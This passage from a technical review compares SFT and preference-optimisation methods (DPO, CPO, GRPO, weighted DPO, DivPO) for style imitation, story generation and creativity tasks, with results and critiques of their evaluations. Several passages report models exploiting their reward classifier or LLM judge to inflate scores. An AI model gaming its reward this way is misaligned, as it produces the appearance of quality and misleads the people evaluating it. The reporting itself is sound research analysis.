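Style improved in every row, though the gain for Gutenberg authors was close to zero on the main measures. There was usually a small loss of meaning. The largest gains were on the students' essays, where training and testing used the same classifier. That classifier identified the writer's native language correctly 71% of the time, so a model could raise its score partly by exploiting the classifier's mistakes.

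When Liu, Agarwal and May asked people to compare essays from the SFT and CPO models with their sources, the raters noticed CPO's damage to the content but not its improvement in style. On a scale from 0 to 2, content preservation averaged 1.27 for SFT and 1.02 for CPO, a much clearer loss than the automatic measure showed. Raters also judged whether each essay was in the source style or the target style. They chose the target 52% of the time for SFT and 54% for CPO, both close to chance.

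The improvement may still be real, because untrained people are poor at recognising an unfamiliar writer. In one example, the CPO model reproduced the target student's lowercase letters, spaces before commas and the misspelling "alot", which the SFT model had missed. A reader looking for those habits would find them. But Thillainathan and colleagues, also using untrained raters, found no significant correlation between human style ratings and their main style score, even though human ratings of meaning did track the automatic ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues' trained writers agreed with one another much more often about style, perhaps because they were trained and had the original passage beside the imitations.

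The loss of meaning occurred because the reward in the 2024 system covered style and length but not content. The reward included length only because early versions of the model sometimes learned to produce empty or very short texts.

Liu and May (2024), in *Style Transfer with Multi-iteration Preference Optimization*, added meaning and fluency to the reward. They multiplied the three scores, but found that the rewrite with the higher combined score could have the lower score for meaning. When this happened in many pairs, training made meaning worse. They therefore adjusted the weights of the scores to make such reversals less common for the quality at risk.

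Their system also generated new pairs after each round of CPO. On 11 styles, including Shakespeare and Twitter posts, the product of the style, meaning and fluency scores rose from 0.264 after SFT to 0.474 after CPO. Part of this large gain may come from imitating better examples, because the chosen rewrites were the best of many attempts and CPO includes training the model to imitate them. Liu and May also saw repetition and invented content in some outputs. Human raters found the text less fluent than that of two competing systems, but they did not rate the SFT model.

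One of their experiments isolates the effect of the rejected text. They always used the best rewrite as the chosen answer and varied the rejected one. The final score was 0.474 when the rejected text was the worst rewrite, 0.412 when it was a random one and 0.384 when it was the second best. A wide gap in quality helped, which fits the suspicion that the rejected attempts in the 325 sonnet pairs were too close to Shakespeare.

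More recently, Liu, Bahja and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to whole stories in *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on imitations of Austen, Dickens, Hardy and Twain, then used GRPO with a reward based mainly on similarity to the author. The final models averaged 0.893 for style, while a much larger model, GPT-oss-120B, scored between 0.37 and 0.66 with a simple prompt. The team did not report a score for the SFT model, so the study can't show how much GRPO adds to SFT.

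The highest scores may also be a warning sign. A score of 1 corresponds to the 75th percentile of similarity between passages from different books by the same author. The Austen model averaged 0.984, so its typical story was more similar to the reference passage than most passages by one real author are to each other. The same program supplied both the reward and the test score, so the model may have learned to raise its score by exaggerating a few features.

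### What a rejected text can teach

A training example from an author's work contains plot, characters and ordinary English as well as the author's style, and SFT raises the probability of all of it. A preference pair can target style more specifically because features common to both texts tend to cancel in the DPO loss. If the two texts describe the same event and only one sounds like the author, the remaining difference is mostly style.

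Training with DPO on a preference pair also leaves room for other good answers. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025), which is about computer code but proves a general result, illustrates this with three possible answers to a prompt. The SFT loss reaches zero only if the chosen answer has a probability of 1, but the DPO loss can reach zero when the chosen answer has a probability of 0.2, the rejected answer 0 and the third answer 0.8. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), which describes a small language model, gives a similar reason for using DPO on open-ended writing. However, the third answer may be bad, as in the catastrophic form of likelihood displacement.

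Zhu's experiment shows how much the construction of the preference pairs matters. Zhu made the rejected answers by removing the character's typical vocabulary from the prompt and running the SFT model again. These answers usually kept the meaning of the sentence but lost the character's voice, while the chosen answers had both.

The model wrote some reasoning before each line of dialogue. In ordinary DPO, the chosen and rejected answers came with different reasoning, so the model could tell them apart without learning anything about the dialogue. It ranked every training pair correctly by step 60, but its style score, counting only rewrites that kept the meaning, stayed at 0.610, the same as the SFT model's.

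Zhu then gave both answers the same reasoning, $t$. The probability of an answer is the probability of its reasoning times the probability of the dialogue given that reasoning. With $t$ shared, the first factor cancels, leaving

$$\Delta_w - \Delta_l = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x,t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x,t)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x,t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x,t)},$$

where $y_w$ and $y_l$ are now only the lines of dialogue. The score rose to 0.632. That is a modest gain, and it may partly reflect heavier use of the characters' favourite words, since those were what the rejected answers lacked. A language model used as a judge rated consistency with the character at 2.79 out of 5 for this SFT model and 3.14 after DPO. A simpler SFT model that wrote no reasoning scored 3.80, so DPO may only have repaired some of the damage done by a more complicated first stage.

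The source of the rejected text also determines which differences a model can learn. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) tested this by training models to write Amazon book reviews as a particular customer would. DPO came closer to the customer's real wording when the rejected reviews were by other customers than when they were by a language model, scoring 0.360 rather than 0.332 on a measure of shared words. With machine-written rejected reviews, a model may mainly learn to sound human, while with other customers' reviews it may learn what sets this customer apart. The evidence is thin, because two other methods in the same test showed no consistent advantage for either kind of rejected review.

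The sonnet pairs were poorly suited to this sort of learning. GPT-2's attempts probably differed from Shakespeare's lines in sense and grammar as well as style, so the contrast mostly pushed the model back towards the text already used for SFT. Chakrabarty and colleagues' comparisons would make better pairs, because both excerpts followed the same outline and trained writers judged which was closer to the author. There are only 240 pairs, spread across 50 authors, but a team could collect more by having a fine-tuned model write several versions of each scene. DPO on readers' judgments of these pairs would test whether a model can learn something about an author's voice from readers that it didn't learn from the author's books.

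## Stories from Reddit writing prompts

The Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts has hundreds of thousands of stories written in reply to premises that users post, and readers upvote the stories they like. Chung and colleagues used these votes to train two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Plain DPO scored higher than SFT on quality but sometimes produced less varied stories. A version of DPO that gives more weight to unusual stories made the output more varied, usually with little loss of quality. However, the quality scores came from a model that predicts votes, and when another team reran the weighted method in 2026, human raters thought its stories were poor.

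### From votes to preference pairs

The training set contained 421,330 stories, averaging about 500 words each, written for 95,805 prompts. The median story had two votes and the most popular had 23,079.

The team paired stories written for the same prompt and labelled the one with more votes as preferred. They started with pairs at least five votes apart, then added closer ones and dropped ties. Each story went into only one pair, because reusing stories had produced worse models in a pilot study. This gave about 210,000 pairs. Some of these labels are weak evidence of quality, since a good story may get few votes because few people saw it.

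DPO ran for three epochs with $\beta = 0.1$, after one epoch of SFT. Both this DPO stage and HumorGen's used LoRA, but this one had ten times the learning rate and 35 times as many preference pairs, so it could change the model much more.

For the evaluation, each model wrote four stories for each of 1,000 new prompts. A small reward model, trained on the Reddit data to predict votes, scored the stories' quality. The team measured the distances between the four stories using two kinds of embeddings (numerical representations of text), one for meaning and one for style.

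### DPO against SFT

Chung and colleagues plot the results instead of listing scores. The order was as follows.

| Source of the stories | Quality score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and other general models | High | Lowest |
| Human writers | Below the general models | Far above the general models |
| SFT | Lowest | Between the general models and human writers |
| ORPO | Above SFT | Same as SFT or lower |
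| DPO | Above SFT and ORPO | Same as SFT or lower, often below ORPO |
| Weighted DPO (Llama, both kinds of diversity) | Near GPT-4o | Near human writers |

Plain DPO therefore improved on SFT, with a loss of diversity that ranged from none to noticeable. Even where the loss was noticeable, DPO's stories were more varied than GPT-4o's, including when GPT-4o was shown its earlier stories and asked for something very different.

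The study did not test a model that continued SFT on the winning stories, so some of the gain may come from extra training on better examples. The SFT model was also weak, as its stories scored below the human stories it was trained on, much as SFT captions for New Yorker cartoons lost to ordinary human entries. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) describes a likely cause. After SFT on human stories, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote stories that looked human on the surface but lost coherence and got stuck in loops.

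That study also tried reinforcement learning with an LLM judge's preferences as the reward, but the model quickly learned to exploit the judge. Adding a discriminator, a model trained to distinguish human-written stories from generated ones, limited this exploitation. Training with the discriminator alone kept the stories close to human writing but raised their win rate only marginally.

The quality score on Reddit stories is fairly rough. On held-out human stories, the correlation between predicted and actual vote rankings was 0.51. Averaging over 4,000 stories removes much of the random error but not any systematic bias. The reward model and DPO learned from the same votes, so both could favour the same incidental features, such as length. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which uses Reddit votes on stories in a similar way, warns that a model can agree with votes on human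 stories and still be unreliable on stories written by the model being trained.

### Giving more weight to unusual stories

Weighted DPO multiplies the loss on each pair by a number $\delta_w$, which measures how far the winning story lies from the other stories on its prompt:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\delta_w \log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big).$$

ORPO can use the same weight. To calculate it, Chung and colleagues take each story's average distance from the others, rescale these averages so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, and scale them again so that they add up to the number of stories.

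Suppose a prompt about a dog on the moon has three stories. A and B are adventures, and C is about loneliness. The distance between A and B is 0.2, between A and C 0.6, and between B and C 0.7.

| Story | Average distance | Rescaled to 0–1 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.65 | 1 | 2.5 |

At the start of training, a pair adds 2.5 × 0.693 = 1.73 to the loss if C is the preferred story, 0.35 if B is, and nothing if A is. The model learns most from stories that are both popular and unusual. Giving A no weight is rather harsh, since it is almost as far from the other stories as B is.

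The method also has no effect on prompts with only two stories. The distance between the stories is the same for both, so each has a weight of 1 and the loss is the same as in plain DPO. At least half of the training prompts had only two stories, so the gains in diversity must come from the rest, which include some very popular prompts with up to 500 stories.

Weighting by meaning or by style made the stories more varied in that respect, and multiplying the square roots of the two weights increased both kinds of variety. Quality usually stayed about the same, but it fell for Llama with the meaning weight and for Mistral with the style weight. Later work on creative tasks adds novelty and surprise to the weighting.

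One prompt read "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now." GPT-4o wrote three stories about a nervous new ruler and one about a newly promoted manager. The weighted Llama model wrote about a bear prince facing an arranged marriage and about a child who discovers, while diving, that the family hunts sea spirits. The diving story has no obvious connection to the prompt. Stories that ignore the prompt can still increase embedding distance, so some of the measured diversity may come from them.

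Chung and colleagues also limited the number of stories per prompt to see how much data the method needs. With more than four stories per prompt, weighted DPO scored close to plain DPO on quality and was more diverse, but its quality fell with four or fewer. They suspected that too many winning stories had a weight of zero. This is plausible because a story's combined weight is zero if it is the most typical of its group in either meaning or style, so two stories in a group of four can have zero weight. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored quality to plain DPO's level, and choosing better winning stories raised it above that level. Both changes lost some of the added diversity.

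### The human evaluation

Five of the paper's authors compared sets of four stories without knowing which model had written them. Each comparison covered 50 prompts, and three people judged each prompt. The figures are the percentages of prompts on which the majority chose each side. The remaining prompts were undecided.

| Question | Weighted DPO | GPT-4o | Weighted DPO | Plain DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
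| Which set has the best story? | 68 | 24 | 50 | 34 |
| Which set is more diverse? | 100 | 0 | 62 | 26 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one in quality between weighted and plain DPO. The judges showed little agreement about diversity in that comparison (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.12). Inconsistent judging usually hides differences instead of creating them, so the greater diversity of weighted DPO is probably real.

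The results on quality are less convincing because the judges read 100-word plot summaries, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instead of the stories. Eight full stories would have been too much to compare at once. But a clumsy or incoherent story can have an interesting plot summary, and the judges couldn't credit GPT-4o for any better prose. The evaluation also left out the SFT model, so the only evidence for DPO's advantage over SFT comes from the vote-predicting model.

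### Choosing rare answers for the pairs

Another way to protect diversity is to change the preference pairs rather than the DPO loss. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called DivPO that does this. The model writes many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. Ordinary DPO might then pair the best answer with the worst. DivPO uses the most unusual of the good answers as the chosen one and the most typical of the bad answers as the rejected one.

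A setting called $\rho$ determines which answers count as good or bad. If scores run from 0.10 to 0.20 and $\rho$ is 30%, answers scoring at least 0.17 are good and those scoring at most 0.13 are bad. When $\rho$ is zero, DivPO uses the same pairs as best-against-worst DPO. In the main version, an answer counts as unusual if the model gave it a low probability.

In the test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct listed five words for a story with a given title. The original Llama model then turned each list into a one-paragraph story. For each title, the table gives the average quality score and the number of different words across 16 attempts.

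| Training | Word lists: quality | Word lists: different words | Stories: quality | Stories: different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 0.1178 | 47.8 | 0.1609 | 765.6 |
| SFT | 0.1752 | 22.8 | 0.1633 | 704.4 |
| DPO | 0.1759 | 31.1 | 0.1638 | 708.1 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 0.1716 | 34.3 | 0.1625 | 736.7 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 0.1645 | 54.3 | 0.1600 | 814.4 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 0.1446 | 72.1 | 0.1528 | 921.1 |

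The comparison between SFT and DPO is cleaner here than in the Reddit study. SFT trained on the highest-scoring of 100 word lists for each title. DPO used the same list as the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected answer. Adding the rejected answers barely changed quality, but the DPO model's word lists stayed more varied than the SFT model's. Both methods trained the model to directly produce lists that it would otherwise have found by best-of-100 sampling.

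DivPO increased variety, but two claims in the paper's abstract need some qualification. The reported 74.6% increase in story diversity compares DivPO at $\rho = 30\%$ with DPO on the five-word lists. For the paragraphs, the increase in different words was 15%, and the quality score was slightly below the original model's. The abstract also describes win rates as similar to those of the baselines, but on the word lists DivPO at this setting beat the original model 67.7% of the time, compared with 83.5% for DPO.

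In a separate test, the models invented random characters. The original Llama model chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. The average share of distinct names, birthplaces and jobs was 24% before training, 20% after offline DPO and 9% after online DPO. Online training can be more prone to this loss of variety because a model that becomes repetitive then learns from its own repetitive answers. Online DivPO raised the share to 54%.

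Chung and colleagues also tried DivPO on Reddit stories. In most settings, it scored slightly higher on quality than plain and weighted DPO, perhaps because it selects the best winners and worst losers. Its stories were less diverse than weighted DPO's but usually slightly more diverse than plain DPO's.

### Comparing groups of stories

Diversity is a property of a set of stories, so another option is to compare whole sets. An earlier method from 2024, multi-sample DPO, takes $k$ winning answers and $k$ losing ones and averages their changes in log-probability:

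$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Delta_{w,i} - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Delta_{l,i}\right)\right).$$

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, tested this method on fiction with more than 8,000 prompts. For the winning groups, Llama 3-8B wrote five stories per prompt, in fantasy, science fiction, mystery, romance and horror. For the losing groups, the older Llama 2-7B wrote five stories with no genre instructions. They then trained Llama 3-8B on these groups.

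GPT-4o answered 14 yes-or-no questions about the quality of each new story. The average number of yes answers was 10.57 for plain DPO, 10.67 for groups of three and 11.48 for groups of five. Genres were also more evenly spread with groups than with plain DPO. The KL divergence from a perfectly even distribution was 0.170 for plain DPO, 0.126 for groups of three and 0.142 for groups of five.

Groups of five gave the best quality but not the most even spread of genres. Larger groups also gave the model more stories to learn from, which could account for some of the improvement. The fiction experiment had no SFT baseline.

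Another possible explanation is noise in the labels. The team labelled every Llama 3 story as better without comparing it with the Llama 2 story, and some of those labels must have been wrong. Averaging over a group makes the overall label more reliable. In a separate test on general requests, groups had an advantage when the labels were assigned this way, but not when GPT-4o judged the groups.

### Emotional arcs and openings

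Stories can use different words and settings and still follow the same pattern. Lanchantin and colleagues publish eight example stories for the title "The City of Lost Sounds". Seven of them, including three of the four from DivPO, begin with "In the City of Lost Sounds". The DivPO stories have a larger vocabulary, with words such as "echoicism" and "mnemonists", but all eight are mostly atmospheric description with little plot.

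*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICML, examines two such patterns: the emotional arc, or how feelings rise and fall over a story, and the type of opening. Both became less varied during training, even with methods designed to preserve diversity. The paper's preliminary explanation is that the preference data slightly favour certain patterns and training amplifies them.

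The theory of DPO allows for this. In Pan and colleagues' formula, when $\beta = 0.1$, DPO multiplies the weight of a type of opening by about 2.6 if it is only 10% more common among chosen stories than rejected ones. Measures based on words or embeddings might not detect the change, because stories with the same opening and arc can look different if their names and settings differ.

### Continued pre-training and reinforcement learning

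Measuring such patterns directly also makes it possible to reward a model for varying them. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, used genre, tone, narrative style and the names in each story. Their system, DivLM, has two stages. The first is continued pre-training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text without prompts. They trained the original Llama-3.1-8B on 18 million tokens of fiction, then restored its ability to follow instructions by adding back part of the difference between the instruction-tuned model and the original:

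$$\theta = \theta_{\text{fiction}} + 0.6\,(\theta_{\text{instruct}} - \theta_{\text{base}}).$$

Adding back the full difference made the model more reliable but left too little room to increase its diversity. With 40% or less of it added back, the model's stories were too poor for the second stage to work.

The second stage was GRPO on 3,000 Reddit prompts, with ten stories per prompt. An LLM judge checked whether each story followed the prompt, was complete and contained no comments outside the story. Stories that passed at least two of these checks could earn a further reward for diversity. For example, every story scores 1 for tone if the ten have the ideal split of 4, 3 and 3 among humorous, sombre and neutral. If seven are sombre, each of those scores 0.5.

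The table shows Llama's results on 100 new prompts. Coverage is the average share of the possible genres, tones and styles that appear in a group of ten stories. The last column gives distance in meaning, which averaged 0.297 for human stories.

| Version | Complete stories | Average quality | Coverage | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned Llama | 72.6% | 0.922 | 0.452 | 0.125 |
| Continued pre-training only | 11.1% | 0.742 | 0.557 | 0.174 |
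| GRPO only | 98.6% | 0.994 | 0.478 | 0.167 |
| Both stages, embedding reward | 85.0% | 0.959 | 0.491 | 0.230 |
| Both stages (DivLM) | 98.5% | 0.990 | 0.672 | 0.226 |
| Weighted DPO | 1.7% | 0.534 | 0.617 | 0.236 |

Continued pre-training made the stories more varied but usually left them unfinished, possibly because passages from novels rarely come to an end. Adding GRPO corrected this and increased diversity further. GRPO alone improved completeness just as much but had a smaller effect on diversity.

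A result from Solati Dehkordi and Lampos supports the workshop paper's criticism. When they replaced the reward for genre, tone, style and names with one for distance between embeddings, distance rose to 0.230, but the outputs covered fewer kinds of story. Coverage fell to 0.491, below its level of 0.557 after pre-training.

DivLM's quality scores mainly show that its stories are complete and on topic, and the same kind of automatic checks supplied the training reward. Human ratings give some independent support. Three people rated groups of five stories for 30 prompts on a scale from 1 to 5, and DivLM averaged 4.02 for quality and 3.87 for diversity. The raters did not score the instruction-tuned model, so their ratings don't show how much training improved it.

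The same raters gave weighted DPO 1.79 for quality and 2.95 for diversity, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim that its quality was close to GPT-4o's. The two teams measured quality differently, and this may explain the gap, since an unfinished story might not be detectable from a vote-predicting model's score or a short plot summary. About 60% of the weighted-DPO stories in the rerun also contained comments outside the story. The model may have learned this from Reddit, where writers often add notes to readers, because the original filters removed only moderators' messages.

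The rerun may also have been a poor version of the method. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos used their own datasets, and researchers usually put more effort into tuning their own system than a rival's. They did not test plain DPO or SFT on the Reddit stories, so it is unclear whether those models have the same faults, or whether people would prefer DPO's stories, which received a higher quality score.

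## Tests of creative thinking

Psychologists often measure creativity with short tasks, such as thinking of unusual uses for a rope or finishing a sentence in an original way. In *Creative Preference Optimization*, Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025) used people's answers to such tasks to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct with SFT, plain DPO and several weighted forms of DPO. In a small human evaluation of the Llama models, the weighted versions nearly always beat SFT but tied with plain DPO. The untuned Llama also did about as well as the DPO models, so DPO's apparently large advantage over SFT may come mostly from repairing damage done in the SFT stage.

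### The MuCE dataset

The training data came from MuCE (Multitask Creativity Evaluation), a collection of more than 200,000 human answers from over 30 creativity assessments. Creativity researchers supplied much of it, and 43% had never been public, so the models are unlikely to have seen those answers. Between 2 and 75 people rated each answer. The team used an algorithm to find the most reliable group of raters for each study, then combined their ratings into a score from 10 to 50. For the prompt "The hot tea is", "boiling" received a low rating and "liquid fire" a high one.

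To build the preference pairs, Ismayilzada and colleagues took English answers on which all the raters agreed and dropped those scoring below 20. They then paired answers to the same prompt whose scores differed by at least five points, limiting how often they reused an answer, and ended up with 42,058 pairs. The SFT set contained the 5,285 preferred answers that scored above 30. The first version of the paper reported 5,275.

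Few of the pairs are creative writing in the usual sense. Scientific hypotheses, experiments and research questions make up 40% of them, and stories less than 4%.

Both stages used LoRA and ran for one epoch. The DPO learning rate was $5 \times 10^{-6}$, ten times HumorGen's. The resulting models ranked over 82% of validation pairs correctly. Unlike HumorGen's DPO model, they had clearly learned preferences that carried over to new answers.

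### Four weights on the DPO loss

The weighted method, called CrPO, extends Chung and colleagues' weighting for unusual stories. It multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by a combination of four scores for the chosen answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = -W \log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big), \qquad W = \sum_{k=1}^{4} \lambda_k s_k.$$

The four scores, $s_1$ to $s_4$, are:

- Diversity, $s_1$, is the answer's average distance in meaning from the other preferred answers to the prompt.
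- Novelty, $s_2$, starts from the average distance in meaning between the words within an answer. The score is the absolute difference between this figure and the same figure for the preferred answers as a group.
- Surprise, $s_3$, is the answer's perplexity under another language model, Gemma-2-27B. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model would be choosing from at each step.
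- Quality, $s_4$, is a score from an existing reward model called Skywork.

The team rescaled each score to run from 0 to 1. In the main experiments, each constant $\lambda_k$ was either 0 or 1, which switched its score off or on. Because novelty is an absolute difference, an answer whose words are unusually close in meaning can score as high on novelty as one whose words are unusually far apart.

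The weights don't depend on how creative the human raters found the answer. CNCL-Penn-State's *MuCE Pref*, the public version of the preference pairs, includes these two chosen answers to a problem about a student who works at a pizzeria:

| Human rating | Diversity | Novelty | Surprise | Quality | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 2.17 |
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 1.45 |

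With all four weights, a pair with the first answer initially adds 2.17 × 0.693 = 1.51 to the loss, and a pair with the second adds 1.00. With the diversity weight alone, they add 0.42 and 0.09, so the second answer has only about a fifth as much influence as the first, even though it has the highest possible human rating.

### Automatic scores

Each model wrote 16 answers to each of 14 new prompts. Five prompts came from tasks used in training and nine from two tasks left out of training (writing poems and completing sentences). Ismayilzada and colleagues measured novelty, diversity and surprise as they had for the weights. For quality, they trained a separate reward model on the MuCE pairs. The results for Llama were as follows.

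| Version | Novelty | Diversity | Surprise | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.05 | 0.21 | 46.28 | 31.59 |
| Novelty weight | 0.10 | 0.36 | 71.75 | 32.56 |
| Diversity weight | 0.09 | 0.46 | 115.73 | 30.42 |
| Surprise weight | 0.08 | 0.44 | 230.91 | 27.39 |
| Novelty, diversity and surprise | 0.09 | 0.43 | 120.07 | 29.24 |
| All four weights | 0.09 | 0.39 | 96.92 | 33.51 |

Each of the three versions with a single weight scored highest on the measure it was trained for. Most weighted versions also beat plain DPO, and Mistral showed the same trends.

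Ismayilzada and colleagues separately tested GPT-4o on finding uses for 25 objects. It scored 0.18 for diversity, compared with 0.43 to 0.49 for the weighted Llama models, but it had the highest quality score, at 32.94. The weighted models' quality scores ranged from 17.91 to 28.87, with the surprise version lowest. The researchers also noticed that the weighted models were more likely to write unsafe or toxic answers, even when the prompt didn't ask for them. The training data included tasks about taking revenge on people.

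The gains in novelty, diversity and surprise are weak evidence of greater creativity because the training loss gave more weight to answers that scored highly on the same measures. Nonsense can also score well on all three. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) found a similar problem with the Divergent Association Task, which measures how unrelated in meaning a set of words is. Two baselines with no creative ability scored higher on it than leading language models. The paper proposes a version that also requires the words to suit a given context.

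Even genuine novelty may not make readers like a text more. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), a language model's novelty ratings were only marginally useful for predicting which of two texts crowd readers preferred.

### The human evaluation

Fifteen people compared sentence endings by the weighted Llama models with endings by four other models and chose the more creative one. There were 320 comparisons, 16 for each pair of models. The table shows the number of comparisons the weighted models won, calculated from the published percentages.

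| Weighted version | Against SFT | Against plain DPO | Against untuned Llama | Against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Diversity | 16 | 11 | 3 | 6 |
| Surprise | 15 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Novelty, diversity and surprise | 16 | 9 | 11 | 9 |
| All four | 15 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Total out of 80 | 74 | 41 | 36 | 37 |

According to the paper's abstract, the new models outperformed strong baselines, including GPT-4o, in the human evaluation. The version with novelty, diversity and surprise weights won a majority against every baseline, but its nine wins out of 16 against GPT-4o could easily be chance. Overall, the weighted versions lost slightly more often than they won against GPT-4o and the untuned Llama. They were also level with plain DPO, so there is no sign here that people noticed the large gains in the automatic scores.

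The evaluation used only four prompts. For each prompt, the team selected the four of each model's 16 answers with the highest sum of novelty, diversity, surprise and quality scores. This could favour the weighted models, since they were trained to do well on those measures. It could also pick out the strangest answers from a model that often writes nonsense. The raters agreed moderately well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.463.

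### NoveltyBench

*NoveltyBench* (2025) is an external test of whether a model can give several different good answers to the same request. Ismayilzada and colleagues used 100 of its prompts, which range from telling a riddle to rolling an imaginary die, and generated ten answers to each. A classifier grouped answers that were effectively the same, and the number of groups was the novelty score.

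The quality score also depends on variety. It assumes that a user reads the answers in order and has an 80% chance of asking for another after each one. If $u_i$ is the reward model's rating of answer $i$, the score is

$$\frac{1-0.8}{1-0.8^{10}} \sum_{i=1}^{10} 0.8^{\,i-1}\, n_i u_i,$$

where $n_i$ is 1 if the answer differs from all the earlier ones and 0 if it repeats one. A model that gives the same answer ten times gets only 22% of the score it would get for ten different answers of equal quality.

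The weighted models set a new record for novelty on the benchmark, but SFT scored slightly higher than them on quality and much higher than the baselines. Those baselines include plain DPO, so SFT appears to beat DPO on quality here, the reverse of their order on the MuCE prompts.

This is surprising, because repetition lowers the quality score and SFT repeated itself more than the weighted models did. Its individual answers must have received higher ratings overall. The ratings came from Skywork, the reward model that also supplied the quality weight, so they should if anything have favoured the models trained with that weight.

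### Plain DPO against SFT

On the MuCE prompts, SFT had the lowest quality score of all the models, and its novelty, diversity and surprise were unremarkable. Plain DPO scored higher on quality, and Ismayilzada and colleagues report that it already outperformed the general models. However, as in the Reddit study, DPO and the reward model that measured quality were trained on the same preferences. That could explain why SFT did so much better on NoveltyBench, which used a different reward model.

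The human evaluation did not compare plain DPO directly with SFT, but the results allow an estimate. The weighted models beat SFT by 74 to 6, or odds of 12.3 to 1, and plain DPO by 41 to 39, or 1.05 to 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, dividing the first odds by the second gives odds of about 11.7 to 1 that DPO would beat SFT, a win rate of about 92%. The exact figure is unreliable because the same answers appeared in many comparisons and there were only four prompts. But the gap is so large that DPO was very probably better than SFT on this task.

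The same calculation suggests that plain DPO would beat the untuned Llama 44% of the time, which is too close to 50% to tell which is better. SFT seems to have made the model much worse, and DPO brought it back to roughly where it started. SFT also made the captions worse in the New Yorker experiment, but there DPO's best captions were clearly better than the untuned model's.

Example answers to the prompt "At a sleepover we ..." show how SFT may have done harm. The SFT model's answer was about playing Twister and putting out phones to see "who was the best twister". It was casual, like many of the human answers, but barely made sense. The plain DPO model generated an idea for an experiment on whether an altered state of consciousness changes someone's personality, which was at least coherent but sounded more like an answer to one of the scientific tasks. Two of the weighted models also generated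 ideas for experiments, on sleep deprivation and on transferring dreams.

The comparison was fairer than it looks from the 5,285 SFT examples and 42,058 DPO pairs. DPO's batches were eight times as large, so if both stages used the same number of GPUs, they made almost the same number of updates. SFT's learning rate was also six times as high. DPO had no better examples to learn from, because the SFT set already included the chosen answers that scored above 30, and the other chosen answers scored only 25 to 30.

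DPO's advantage therefore probably came from the rejected answers or from the extra training. People wrote both answers in each pair, so the contrast could teach the model which answers people found creative without teaching it to write like a study participant. The study didn't test this more directly by continuing SFT on the chosen answers, but more SFT on similar answers seems unlikely to have repaired a model that SFT had made worse.

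*Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues, 2026) later compared the same Llama models with brain scans of people thinking of uses for objects. It tested whether objects that produced similar patterns of activity in the brain also did so in the model. After the models had written their answers, both the SFT and plain DPO versions showed positive alignment with brain activity from people who gave less creative answers. Only the version with all four weights did not. On this measure, plain DPO did not set the model apart from SFT as the full weighting did. This doesn't contradict the human evaluation, because the measure concerns patterns inside the model and not the quality of its answers.

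It is also uncertain how far DPO's advantage extends to longer writing. Some prompts asked for a use for an object in at most 17 words or a metaphor in at most ten, and the human evaluation covered only single sentences. Raters judged how original the ideas were, which is only part of what makes a joke or story good. The poems, limited to 150 words, came closest to finished creative writing, but the team averaged the poem scores with those for the other tasks.

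## What each training stage does to a general model's fiction

Most people who ask a language model for a story use a general assistant, trained with SFT and preference optimisation on all kinds of requests. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compared the stories and poems these models write at successive training stages. Both SFT and DPO made the output more uniform, though the studies differ on which had the larger effect. The studies measured quality much less thoroughly than variety.

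### One model at four stages

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, made the most detailed comparison of these stages. They used four versions of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model: the base model, trained only to predict text, and the versions after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Each version continued 3,023 stories from The New Yorker, 230 from writing workshops and 100 from StoryStar, a self-publishing site. They cut each story off at four points, from 40% to 90% of the way through, and generated five endings at each point to compare with the author's own.

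To measure theme, they calculated the distance in meaning between each sentence and the next, then divided the standard deviation of those distances by their mean. A story scores high if it stays on one subject and then changes abruptly, and low if it shifts by the same amount with every sentence. For emotion, they used a classifier that gave each sentence a single label, and for style, they used embeddings designed to ignore content. These are the results for The New Yorker.

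| Measure | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of theme | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21.0% | 32.5% | 26.0% | 13.6% | 13.0% |
| Conflict | 20.0% | 46.7% | 10.6% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| Neutral | 28.7% | 13.2% | 35.0% | 43.1% | 45.1% |
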